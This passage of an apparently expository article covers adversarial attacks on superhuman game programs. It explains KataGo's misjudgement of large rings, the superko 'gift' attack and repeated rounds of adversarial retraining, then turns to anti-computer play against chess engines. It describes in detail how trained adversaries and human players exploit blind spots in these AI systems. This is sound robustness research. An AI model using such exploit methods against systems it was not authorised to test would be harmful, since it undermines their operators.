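In a ring, every liberty can reach a stone from both directions, and the totals can keep going round. For example, if a ring of 20 stones has four liberties in all, a stone with none of its own would receive four from each side after 20 steps, making eight, and a total of 16 after 40 steps. The group would then look safe, although having only four liberties puts it in danger. These numbers are only an illustration, as nobody has read the actual calculation out of the network. To count correctly, the network would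 have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which takes more of its capacity.

Wu supported this with edited positions. When he broke a ring while keeping the inner stones surrounded, the misjudgement went away. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were inside or outside. One reader doubted the theory because KataGo can solve other problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu answered that this was evidence for the theory, because the program handled such problems until a large ring was present.

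Wang and colleagues found much the same in their own pairs of positions. Changing the colour of one stone could complete or break a ring while leaving the best moves the same and the score within a point, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. A few groups of units in the network's 26th layer also responded very differently to the two. This suggests where the mistake shows up, but does not show that the network is counting liberties twice.

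Wu said he was more than 70% confident that the trouble came from the combination of a convolutional network and a shortage of examples. He was less sure of the details.

Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. In professional Go, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the news. At a rate of one in a thousand, KataGo would have met tens of thousands of such rings in its 57 million training games, but training does little to replace a counting method that is right in more than 99.9% of games.

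Self-play also makes the shortage hard to correct. To punish the mistake, one copy of KataGo would have to spend dozens of moves surrounding a group that its own network rates as safe. A player with the same blind spot has no reason to do that. When Wu began starting a small fraction of training games from positions with rings, in December 2022, the network's judgement of many of them changed dramatically within two months. He took this as a sign that they had previously been much too rare. (New versions of the attack got past this training.)

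Later work supports the part of Wu's account about the network's design. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other included Transformer blocks, which let every point on the board exchange information with every other in a single step. On 24 games from the original attack, the mixed network's average squared error in recognising rings was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional one, and the probability of a successful attack was 24%, compared with 70%.

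Those improvements are large, but they were measured on few games and with networks much weaker than KataGo. The design cannot be the only cause, since *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a program built on Transformers was still vulnerable. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea how such a test would turn out.

### Whether other programs share the weakness

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, with no further training, against two other superhuman programs, since another program might still have met the no-exploit standard if KataGo alone misjudged rings. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). It won these games by capturing rings, even though it still predicted its opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo.

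Pelrine's results against Leela Zero make it unlikely that the other programs were mostly safe, despite such low win rates. Wu entered positions with rings into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and found that all three programs misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did. The programs differ more in the moves they play before such positions arise. When a program rates several moves as easy wins, it may happen to choose one that spoils the trap without having detected any danger. The adversary had learned which moves KataGo tends to choose, but a human player can adjust to another program's choices during the game.

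Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), working separately, had already attacked a copy of AlphaZero. In *Approximate Exploitability*, they also trained a program to find the best reply to a fixed opponent. Wang and colleagues report that this program won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it examined 800 positions per move. The copy was private and never played a human, so its strength at 800 positions per move is hard to estimate. Three comparisons place it anywhere from the world's top 300 players to slightly above the best human.

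FAR AI called the two attacks distinct and took them together as strong evidence that programs trained like AlphaZero are inherently vulnerable. The distinction is doubtful, because one reader noticed that an early version of the AlphaZero paper described a glitch in how the program evaluated passing at the end of the game, which sounds much like the passing attack on KataGo. The AlphaZero result independently shows that this kind of training leaves weaknesses that another program can find, but not that a person could use one.

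### Why no set of ratings fits

KataGo beats the novice, the novice beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Elo ratings cannot fit these results, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats, and no three numbers can satisfy all three conditions.

The margins here are far from small. Solving Elo's formula for the difference in rating, a player who scores a fraction p has a lead of

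400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

The adversary won 97.3% of its games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, which corresponds to a lead of about 623 Elo points. KataGo is rated about 4500 at only 512 visits, so the adversary's rating would have to be at least 5,123. That is nearly 1,280 points above the best human player at the time, and at that rating the adversary would lose to that player about once in 1,570 games. Even if every opponent had been a world champion, it should have lost only once or twice in its 2,300 games on KGS, but it ended up with a novice's rank. That rank is better evidence of the adversary's weakness than Tony Wang's two wins against it, because an equally matched player would win both games a quarter of the time.

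Fitting the ratings as closely as possible does not help much either. If each of the three players beat the next 97.3% of the time, none would have a better claim to first place than the others, so the best-fitting ratings would be equal and predict a score of 50% for every pairing.

Researchers already knew that Elo has trouble with cycles. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites work from 2018 that found them among Go programs. In *On the Limitations of Elo*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) proved that the system can fail even without a cycle, because it requires the differences between ratings to add up. Without a cycle, the players still have a correct order that a better method can recover, but the adversary, KataGo and the novice form a cycle, so they have no correct order.

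The triangle is also relevant to a theory about games in general. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles are common among players of middling or low strength and become rarer near perfect play. A plot with strength on the vertical axis and the amount of cycling on the horizontal axis looks like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends.

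*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) pictures a game's strategies as a spinning top, widest at middling skill, where many strategies beat one another in cycles. It proved that this middle is enormous in Go. Two players can use their opening moves on one half of the board to signal which strategy they are following, while either side can still win. They can then follow a prearranged table that dictates which of them will lose. Since the players can signal at least 1,000 bits of information, there is a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No one would play these strategies in earnest, so the proof is weak evidence about ordinary play. For that, the paper relied on experiments with nine games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) later examined over a billion human games of chess and concluded that they also fit the spinning top.

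Wang and colleagues read the theory as implying that comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive, and presented their triangle as evidence against this. The theory's definitions sort strategies into layers such that everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one, so cycles can occur only within a layer. If KataGo were in a higher layer than the novice, it would also be in a higher layer than the adversary, because the adversary loses to the novice and so cannot be in a layer above the novice's. KataGo would then have to beat the adversary, but the adversary wins. The three must therefore share a layer.

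This does not contradict the theory outright, because the theory does not specify how close to perfect play a program must come before the top narrows. But a program that beats every professional is not necessarily in the narrow part. The billion chess games could not have revealed the problem, since they came from people playing in the ordinary way, none of whom had trained from the beginning to beat a single opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues had warned that a program trained to beat a particular set of opponents might find a very weak strategy that beats them. They mentioned the exploits that human players had found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

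## Attempts to remove the weakness from Go programs

In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's creator, began trying to remove the weakness through training. He started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions that contained large rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that Go players online then found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. The developers added positions with these rings too, and the share of games starting from hand-written positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

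The same remedy had worked before. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the flying knife, the long corner sequence that Shin Jin-seo chose in the second game of his 2026 match, so the developers added positions from it to the training games. A member of the team that had attacked KataGo wrote in a 2023 comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that exploiting known weaknesses of this kind no longer won consistently against it.

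The flying knife is a single long, branching sequence in one corner, but a ring can be almost any size and form almost anywhere on the board.

### Training on positions with rings

The repair took several hundred million training steps, but by December 2023 the original adversary no longer won any games against KataGo's strongest network.

In 2023 Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their old adversary, or trained it further, against a KataGo network that had five months of training on ring positions. The fine-tuned adversary won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

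Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original attack, repeated the exercise against the network of December 2023, which had received about 3.3 times as much ring training. Their fine-tuned adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect that the retraining had left fewer weaknesses, so the adversary had to rely on a narrow one.

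In February 2024 Wu added positions from these games to the training data. The adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, a faster drop than the first adversary's. The researchers then fine-tuned another adversary against a network from May 2024. This adversary made a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

After a year of extra practice with rings, the next attack did not take more computing. Fine-tuning the adversary took the equivalent of about 1,155 days on a single V100 graphics card for the network of May 2023, 1,098 for that of December 2023 and 293 for that of May 2024. Three runs are too few to establish a falling trend, and each started from an adversary that could already build rings. The researchers think the 1,098-day run was slow partly because of its long training schedule and partly because of bad luck.

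### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary against the December 2023 network from a much earlier starting point, before the original adversary had discovered rings, in the hope that it would find a different attack. It did, and won 91% of games against the network playing at 512 visits, after 6% as much training as KataGo had received. They estimate that the network is already stronger than any human at 64 visits.

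The attack uses the superko rule, which forbids a move that would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo has surrounded an enemy group that will die because it cannot make a second eye. A single KataGo stone sits next to that group. KataGo needlessly places another stone beside this one, and the adversary captures both. Recapturing one stone would restore the position from before KataGo added the second stone, so the rule forbids it. The adversary uses the spare move to make its second eye, which saves the group.

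One game on the project's page *Positional adversarial training* shows how long this can take. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless, and repeated the offer several times. After the adversary made an eye at the top of the board with move 263, offering more stones there would be disastrous, but KataGo did so at move 344. It did the same on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

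The error is odd, because the network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. Wu looked at the network's raw outputs and found that its predictions in these positions stayed the same whichever superko rule was in force. In the comments under *Beyond the board*, a 2024 post about the research, he suggested that this happens because the same shape comes up fairly often in ordinary games, where the order of moves is different and the gift does no harm. The rule almost never matters, so training has done little to teach the network the one case in which it does.

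Wu described the gift as a blind spot two or three moves deep. Search can reach that depth, which is why the attack weakens quickly above about 1,024 visits. After he added positions from the attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had other aims besides withstanding attacks, and devoted only a tiny part of the training to rings. Tseng and colleagues tested what would happen if they made defence the priority. They took the KataGo network that the original adversary had beaten and trained it until it stopped improving against that adversary. Then they fine-tuned the adversary against the hardened network, hardened the network again, and so on for nine rounds. In each round of defence, the network played 18% of its games against the latest adversary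 and the rest against itself, which preserved its ordinary strength.

Fixing a known attack took little computing. The nine rounds of defence took 282 days of V100 computing in total, and some took fewer than a dozen. At 256 visits, the network soon beat each adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games, but it seldom reached 100%, even against opponents that play Go very badly. It also became weaker at ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final network rated 107 Elo points below the starting network, though still far above any human.

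Finding new attacks took 5,114 days of computing time, about 18 times as much as defending against them. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly once the network examined even 16 positions per move. But the ninth adversary, which was trained for longer, beat the final network and all the earlier ones. It won 59% of games against the final network when that network examined 4,096 positions per move, and 42% when it examined 65,536.

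All nine adversaries captured rings. They varied the ring's size and position, but mainly they varied the group inside it. This was a small living group in the first round and a very large one in the second. Later groups involved ko, a fight in which the players take turns capturing a single stone, and in the last round the inner group was a small diamond. A person who could refute one of these attacks could almost certainly refute them all, since capturing the inner group in time is usually enough, but the network had to learn to refute each one separately.

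An adversary from the ninth round has already trained against earlier versions of the network. To test the final network against unfamiliar opponents, the researchers trained two more adversaries that had never played those versions. One started from the same early point as the gift adversary, before any training in capturing rings, but learned to capture them. It led the network to link its ring with bamboo joints, a normally reliable connection made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them, and then threatened to cut one. The network defended the joint and lost the whole ring, though it could have saved it by capturing one of several loose stones nearby. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

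The other new adversary began its games by passing repeatedly. In one game on the page *Iterated adversarial training*, it placed its first stone on move 9. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096 visits.

### A transformer in place of a convolutional network

Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's theory that the convolutional design partly caused the weakness. They trained a Go program from scratch, replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which is built from Transformer blocks. They otherwise followed KataGo's method, including self-play, and gave the program no special practice with rings.

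They estimated that the resulting program was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits and superhuman at 65,536. The page *Vision transformer* gives the records of three games against professionals, two of which the program won. It lost to Ryan Li, a fourth-dan professional, who played the flying knife sequence. The program misplayed it much as early versions of KataGo had, because its training had not included the positions that corrected KataGo's play. It won the rematch after Li agreed to avoid the sequence. One game is little evidence, but it is consistent with the view that the extra positions were what had corrected KataGo's play.

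Rings also defeated the transformer. The original adversary, without further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a fine-tuned version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The fine-tuning took 409 V100 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer, and the adversary had received far more training than the transformer even before fine-tuning. The result is therefore good evidence that the weakness exists, but it provides little evidence about how much computing someone would need to find it from scratch.

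The researchers also built a position on a small 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at about 80%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. A board this small should be easier to process as a whole, so they doubted that a slightly deeper transformer would have avoided the problem, but they did not rule out that a much deeper one would.

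As the transformer improved during training, it became more vulnerable to the original adversary. So did a small convolutional network that the researchers trained with the same settings for comparison, although it became vulnerable at a lower level of skill. This may mean that transformers resist the attack a little better. The smaller experiment by Ju and colleagues also suggests this, since a mixed network fell to the attack less often than a convolutional one.

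So the weakness can occur without a convolutional design, though that design may make it worse. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, but they did not test this directly.

### What more search does

Every adversary did worse when its victim searched more, but some declined much faster than others. In the table, each adversary examined 600 positions per move, and its training compute includes that of any earlier adversary it started from.

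| Victim | Adversary | Training cost compared with victim's | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring, nearly fixed inner shape | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round network | Ninth-round ring | 26% | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round network | Ring with bamboo joints | 5% | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
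| Nine-round network | Ring after early passes | 9% | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

Tseng and colleagues reduced the adversaries' search to test whether those with high scores at 512 visits won only because they looked further ahead than their victims. With 64 visits, the gift adversary and the two newcomers from the nine-round experiment still won between 55% and 91% of games against victims with 512. With no search, they won between 13% and 29%.

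Search also increases the computing needed to find an attack, because the adversary must train against a slower opponent. The bamboo-joint adversary took about 500 days of computing to win more than 60% of games at 256 visits. Reaching the same win rate at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much computing, and after that the adversary stopped improving.

The ninth-round adversary won 42% of games against a victim searching with 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against more than 512. The researchers also compared each victim's results with its results against a copy of itself limited to a fixed amount of search. The victim needed more search to get ahead of the strongest adversaries than to get ahead of its own copy, even though those adversaries are weak players by any ordinary measure.

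### Which attacks a person has carried out

Most of these numbers come from games between programs. The no-exploit standard concerns whether a person can exploit a program unaided, and the evidence on that consists of a few games by Kellin Pelrine, who studied the adversaries' game records and then played without computer help.

He reproduced the gift attack on 10 March 2024 against the KataGo network of December 2023, but only when it examined a single position per move (one visit). At 256 and 512 visits, he set up the right shapes, but KataGo never offered the gift. The researchers explain that KataGo must rate the area highly enough to play there but not search it enough to read the next few moves. The program that discovered the attack can create these conditions at 512 visits, but a person apparently can't.

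Rings were easier to use against stronger settings. On 19 May 2024, after more than 20 failed attempts, Pelrine beat the same network at 512 visits by copying the adversary with the nearly fixed shape. He succeeded when he made his last threat against the ring also threaten a valuable group of stones at its tail, so the move looked natural for another reason. KataGo let him take the tail. It could still have saved the ring and kept a considerable lead, but it played elsewhere.

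The larger ring gave him less trouble. On 4 July 2024, he used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He also beat the transformer with a ring at 65,536 visits, which the researchers called the easiest of the four attacks to execute. In that game the transformer ran in a faster but slightly weaker mode, which they rated at about the level of the best human professionals rather than above it.

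These wins are weaker evidence than Pelrine's 14 out of 15 in 2023. An exploit, as defined at the start, has to win reliably, and one success after 20 failures is not reliable. Winning one in three is remarkable against a program that should beat the world champion nearly every time, but still a losing record. But he was learning as he played and stopped counting once he had won, so the figures probably understate what he could do with practice. The researchers thought the larger ring would work for people against even deeper search. They reported no human win against the network of May 2024 or the program produced by the nine rounds.

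Tseng and colleagues judged their programs by a stricter test, which they call human robustness. An imagined observer who can see everything stops the game at a critical move and lets an ordinary competent player choose instead. The program fails if that player would consistently do much better. All the programs they tested failed, because an amateur would capture the inner group or decline to make the gift. But a program that fails this test could still meet the no-exploit standard, provided that only another machine could steer it into the losing position. As far as anyone has shown, only a machine can carry out the gift attack at 512 visits.

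### Does retraining only move the hole?

In the 2023 discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter predicted that retraining would move the weakness around the board without removing it. In the commenter's example, a network that cannot recognize rings in general loses to rings in the top left corner and learns to guard against them there. The adversary then moves to the top right, where the network learns the same lesson but forgets what it learned about the top left. This cycle would continue forever.

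One reader of the original results regarded the weakness as a curiosity that more training would almost certainly remove. Wu was more cautious. After KataGo had trained on ring positions for two months, he reported that its judgement was still improving with each new network, but that some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn than others.

The forgetting did not happen. In the nine-round experiment, later networks kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because the training data still included all the old games. KataGo's own networks also kept their resistance to the original attack. Weaknesses generally stayed fixed, so the attackers had to look for new ones. Up to the middle of 2024 they always found one, so the commenter was right about the outcome but wrong about the mechanism. The commenter had also suspected that convolutions might be to blame. The writer Gwern, who had suspected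 the same, conceded in a comment on *Beyond the board* that this looked mistaken after the transformer experiment.

Wu's account of why another weakness always remains is more convincing. Positions with rings vary in tactically important ways. The ring may have a large eye, a small one or none, and it may be solid or loosely connected. The group inside may be dead, alive or unsettled, and the ring may be racing to capture an outside group, making eyes of its own, or both. These four features give 54 combinations, without counting the size of the ring, the liberties of each group or the presence of a ko. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play produces millions of them. An adversary finds one or two ring positions that a program misplays, more or less by accident, and gains nothing by finding the rest.

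On this account, the optimists could still be right, because the network need not see every case on the long list if it begins to generalise. The experiments do refute the hope that a small amount of training would be enough. The May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much ring training as the May 2023 one, yet its attacker did better at 4,096 visits (75% against 47%), although the two adversaries differed too much for the comparison to show that the training backfired. Nobody has tried a very large amount of training. Even in the nine-round experiment, the network met only nine adversaries, because each new one was so expensive to train.

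Tseng and colleagues therefore proposed looking for ways to generate attacks with less computation, so that a network could practise against many more of them. They also suggested training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy, or updating the program while someone is trying to exploit it. None of these ideas had been tested on a superhuman Go program when they wrote. Adam Gleave, a member of the team, told Scientific American in 2024 that such vulnerabilities "will be difficult to eliminate".

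### The position in 2025 and 2026

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, but it was not the best available at the time. KataGo's training site had published the first network in a larger and stronger series on 2 May 2024. The researchers did not attack that series because they would have had to rework their own software to support it.

KataGo has changed considerably since. The site added a network trained with a new optimisation method in March 2026 and a much larger one on 8 April 2026, which was the strongest with a reliable rating in July. By then volunteers had contributed more than 95 million training games. However, the ratings are calculated from games between KataGo networks, and according to the site this may inflate them slightly. A blind spot shared by all the networks would also not show up in the ratings.

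KataGo's release notes from July 2024 to *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), published on 25 May 2026, never mention rings. This is little evidence either way, because any repair would be in the networks and their training games rather than in the software that runs them. An October 2025 change does concern blind spots. If a user analysing a game leads KataGo to a good move it had overlooked, an experimental option lets it retain that finding when the user steps back to an earlier position. This helps someone studying a game, but in actual play an opponent may not reveal the refutation before KataGo has to move.

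The May 2026 release also added experimental support for training transformers. By late August the developers had released version 1.18.1, which the Go practice program KaTrain had adopted, and a transformer network for general use. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the game-analysis website AI Sensei, reported stronger analysis at about the same speed and "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but did not mention any test with rings. The 2024 experiment, in which a transformer was defeated, gives no reason to assume that KataGo's is immune. But that transformer was small and had no training on rings, so its defeat does not show that KataGo's is vulnerable either.

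Pelrine's win on 4 July 2024 appears to be the latest published case of a person beating KataGo with the exploit. The latest successful attack by a program appears to be the large-ring adversary from the same summer. Nobody seems to have published a serious attempt against any of the networks released since, so as of December 2026 it is unknown whether the best Go program meets the no-exploit standard. Running the old adversaries against it would be easy but would not settle much, because every retrained network so far has beaten the old adversaries and lost to a new one.

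## Chess: how play designed to confuse computers stopped working

Chess is the most common example of a game that humans have lost for good. Taran cited it in the 2023 argument over the word "solved", and one proposed scale of machine ability uses it to illustrate the final stage. But chess programs once had weaknesses, and some players became expert at exploiting them. Chess therefore has a record of such methods working and then failing, which Go does not yet have.

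### Locked pawns and the horizon

Pawns in chess move only forwards and capture diagonally, so two opposing pawns that meet head-on block each other. When enough pawns are blocked, the other pieces have few ways through, and players call the position closed. Players give the pieces rough values: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

A traditional chess program searches sequences of moves down to some depth. It scores the positions at the end with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up the pieces and features such as space and king safety. It picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. Anything that would happen beyond the search depth, a limit programmers call the horizon, has no effect on the choice.

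In an open position the horizon does little harm, because most mistakes lose material within a few moves and the search finds them. But suppose that in a closed position a program looks eight moves ahead for each side, and its opponent has a plan that takes 20 moves to win a pawn. Nearly every position the search reaches will have the same material as the current one, so the program has little basis for choosing a useful move over a pointless one. A person can see, without calculating each move, that the plan will work.

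Computers made a related error with fortresses. A fortress is a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break despite its extra pieces. The game is a draw, but a formula that counts pieces still shows a large advantage. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

### Nakamura against Rybka, 2008

Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes a game that combined all of this. Nakamura, an American grandmaster, played Rybka, the top program of the time, on the Internet Chess Club. Each side had three minutes for the whole game.

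Nakamura let Rybka gain space by pushing its pawns until the board was completely blocked, rather than trying to punish a poor opening. Then he twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece. By the usual piece values this put Rybka about four points ahead, but its rooks had no open lines to use. Rybka shuffled its pieces until the fifty-move rule was about to end the game, then made the serious mistake of pushing a pawn to avoid the draw. It was also very short of time and missed a chance to set up a fortress of its own. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops for fun, and gave checkmate on move 271, having spent about two thirds of a second on each move.

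Rybka's error was to count material at full value in a position where the material was useless. On its own, that error would only have led to a draw. It lost the game because of how a program compares a draw with everything else. Say the formula puts the program four points ahead. Once the fifty-move limit comes within the horizon, every sequence of waiting moves scores 0. A pawn push that wrecks the position may still score +2, since the formula goes on counting the extra material, so the program pushes the pawn. (The numbers are invented, but Copeland's account of the game fits this explanation.)

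Copeland remembers watching other masters do this too. They scraped draws by closing the position and then found ways to win by trial and error, while the engine repeated the same strategic mistakes from game to game. Mackenzie (2008), in *More on computers and humans*, relays a reader's report that Nakamura drew even faster games from a blockade while a piece or two behind. The computer's rating was 3600 and his was 3300, so Elo's formula gave him an expected score of 0.15 and every draw raised his rating.

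Players didn't have to be grandmasters to beat a computer this way. Pablo Restrepo, who describes himself as a simple street fighter, posted a three-minute win from March 2008 over the program Fritz 11 in the forum thread *Father very fanny again! :-)*. The position he gives after White's 133rd move still has all 16 pawns on the board, and each side has lost only a bishop.

These were human-simple methods, though nobody seems to have recorded how often they won rather than drew. The difference matters more in chess than in Go because nearly all experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, the value of the game is ½, and a person who can always draw against a program gets only what perfect play would allow. The program would still meet the no-exploit standard, which it fails only if it loses more than it wins.

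### The matches against champions

Tricks against computers worked better in blitz, because the programs had little time to search and the humans were following a plan they already knew. The famous matches were played at slower time controls.

| Year | Player and program | Games | Player's score | What the player could study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Garry Kasparov, Deep Blue | 6 | 2½–3½ | None of the new version's practice games |
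| 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik, Deep Fritz | 8 | 4–4 | A copy of the program |
| 2005 | Michael Adams, Hydra | 6 | ½–5½ | No copy |
| 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik, Deep Fritz | 6 | 2–4 | A copy of the program |

Kasparov was world champion when he lost to Deep Blue, IBM's purpose-built machine, and he had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. He asked to see games the new version had played, but IBM refused, so he practised against commercial programs. In the third game of the match he opened by moving a pawn one square, an odd choice meant to take the machine out of its prepared openings, and he drew.

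Kramnik was better informed in 2002. He won two of the first three games by playing quietly and exchanging queens early, which reduces the tactical complications that programs handle best. He then lost the fifth game through a blunder and the sixth after an ambitious sacrifice. In 2003, Kasparov drew matches with two other programs. In one game against X3D Fritz, he locked the pawns and won while the program moved its pieces back and forth aimlessly.

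The table is too little evidence to conclude that players did well when they could study the program and badly when they could not. Adams was not as strong as Kramnik, and his opponent, Hydra, ran on a cluster of special hardware, so he would probably have lost even with a copy. In the more informative 2006 match, Kramnik, again a world champion, had a copy in advance and could see the program's prepared opening moves on a screen during play. His preparation was still good enough to draw four games, but it no longer produced wins, and he lost the other two games, one of them by overlooking a checkmate in one move.

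Ruslan Ponomariov's victory over Fritz in November 2005 is usually cited as the last time a person beat a leading program in a normal tournament game. Closed positions continued to cause programs trouble for a little longer. ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match* reports that in 2008 Rybka started two games against the grandmaster Vadim Milov a pawn down. One was an early draw, while the other quickly became closed and turned into "a disaster for Rybka".

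### What closed the gap

Faster computers let programs look further ahead, and so did better ways of discarding unpromising moves. A plan too long for a program to foresee in 2002 might be well within its search ten years later. Programmers also knew about the blockades and could adjust the formulas. The grandmaster Naroditsky wrote in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* that even Magnus Carlsen would have no chance in a short match against Stockfish 5, then the latest version of what is now the strongest traditional engine. The experiment he was describing instead tested whether a grandmaster could beat Stockfish with help from the 2008 Rybka.

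Neural networks then replaced the hand-written formulas. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by self-play in 2017 and beat Stockfish 8, and volunteers built an open version of the same design, Leela Chess Zero. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that, up to version 11, people wrote Stockfish's evaluation by hand from chess concepts such as the activity of the pieces. Version 12, in 2020, added a small, fast network of a type that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Programmers trained it to predict the score the old formula would give after a search of moderate depth. The score for each position at the end of a sequence therefore already reflects some further moves, which has an effect like searching deeper. Evaluation became about half as fast, but Stockfish still played much better.

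*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) re-examined two key positions that Stockfish 8 had misjudged in its losses to AlphaZero. Stockfish 12 and 14 both evaluated one of them as completely equal. In *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal*, a report on a leading engine championship, the grandmaster Sadler compared the old and new evaluations in matches of his own. He was most surprised that the version with the network also defended better, since defence is not usually a strength of programs that teach themselves.

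The new designs still had old faults at first. In 2018 grandmaster Andrew Tang played very fast games against an early version of Leela running on an ordinary graphics card. According to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*, he scored 4 points out of 44, with one win and six draws. Lichess thought Leela would have avoided the blunder that led to its one loss if it had spent a quarter of a second on the move.

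TechSpot puts modern Stockfish's rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above Carlsen's highest. Taken literally, that gap gives Carlsen at his peak an expected score of just over 1%, the equivalent of one draw and no wins in about 43 games. The figure is rough because chess engines' ratings, like KataGo's, come mostly from games between programs.

### Errors that remain

Stockfish still misjudges fortresses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game from an engine tournament in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress and drew. Stockfish put its own advantage at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its estimate stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A score of +3 normally means a better than 99% chance of winning.

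*Diversifying AI* (2023) tested engines on composed positions of a kind that the physicist Roger Penrose made famous. In one, White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, a bishop and nine pawns, but its king, queen and rooks are blocked from moving. This position could never arise in a game, because each side starts with only eight pawns. It is a draw, but Stockfish fails to recognise this. Stockfish did better on some of the other positions, apparently because they left fewer variations to calculate.

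Engines are also inconsistent. Under the rules of chess, some pairs of positions must have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image when neither side can castle. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found that Leela and Stockfish sometimes evaluate the two positions in such a pair differently, which means at least one of the two evaluations is wrong.

A wrong evaluation helps the opponent only if it leads the program to play a bad move that the opponent can punish. A program that misjudges a fortress usually loses half a point, because it steers towards a position it evaluates as winning and then can't win it. For a person to win, the program would also have to ruin its position to avoid the draw, as Rybka did. The person would then have to beat an engine that calculates almost perfectly once the position opens. In the tournament game above, Stockfish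 misjudged the position for 100 moves but didn't lose.

Another engine can sometimes exploit Stockfish's misjudgments. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* also reports a game that Leela won after Stockfish, despite searching hundreds of millions of positions, took several moves longer than Leela to detect that it was in trouble. The Spectator shows a position that Stockfish evaluated as a certain win for White until Leela produced a resource it had missed. The full exploitability of Stockfish may therefore well be above zero, although these were isolated games and Stockfish won the match that The Spectator describes. Nobody has shown a person exploiting Stockfish in this way.

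People occasionally claim that anti-computer play still works. The blog post *How I won Stockfish level 8 from the starting chess position* records a win against the highest level that Lichess offers casual players, using a solid and slightly passive opening. It repeats the old advice to keep the position closed, though most of its advice is about how to get a draw. But level 8 thinks only briefly about each move, and the post covers a single win without saying how many attempts came before it.

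### Playing without a knight, a rook or a queen

The Leela volunteers have revived odds games, the chess equivalent of handicap games in Go. Anyone can challenge their programs on Lichess. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs the programs on his home computers.

| Date | Human side | Leela plays without | Time for each player | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Fast, mixed | 7–3 |
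| By November 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 s a move | 3–15 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Fast, mixed | 4½–9½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 4½–3½ |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 2–14 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 9–22 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen (Xiong without a knight) | 3 min + 1 s | 20–14 |

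Navara and Liang had almost the same rating. Their results differed largely because the volunteers had trained a new network specially for these games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The Lenderman games were unofficial, but Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) notes that no engine had ever won an official match against a grandmaster at that handicap and speed.

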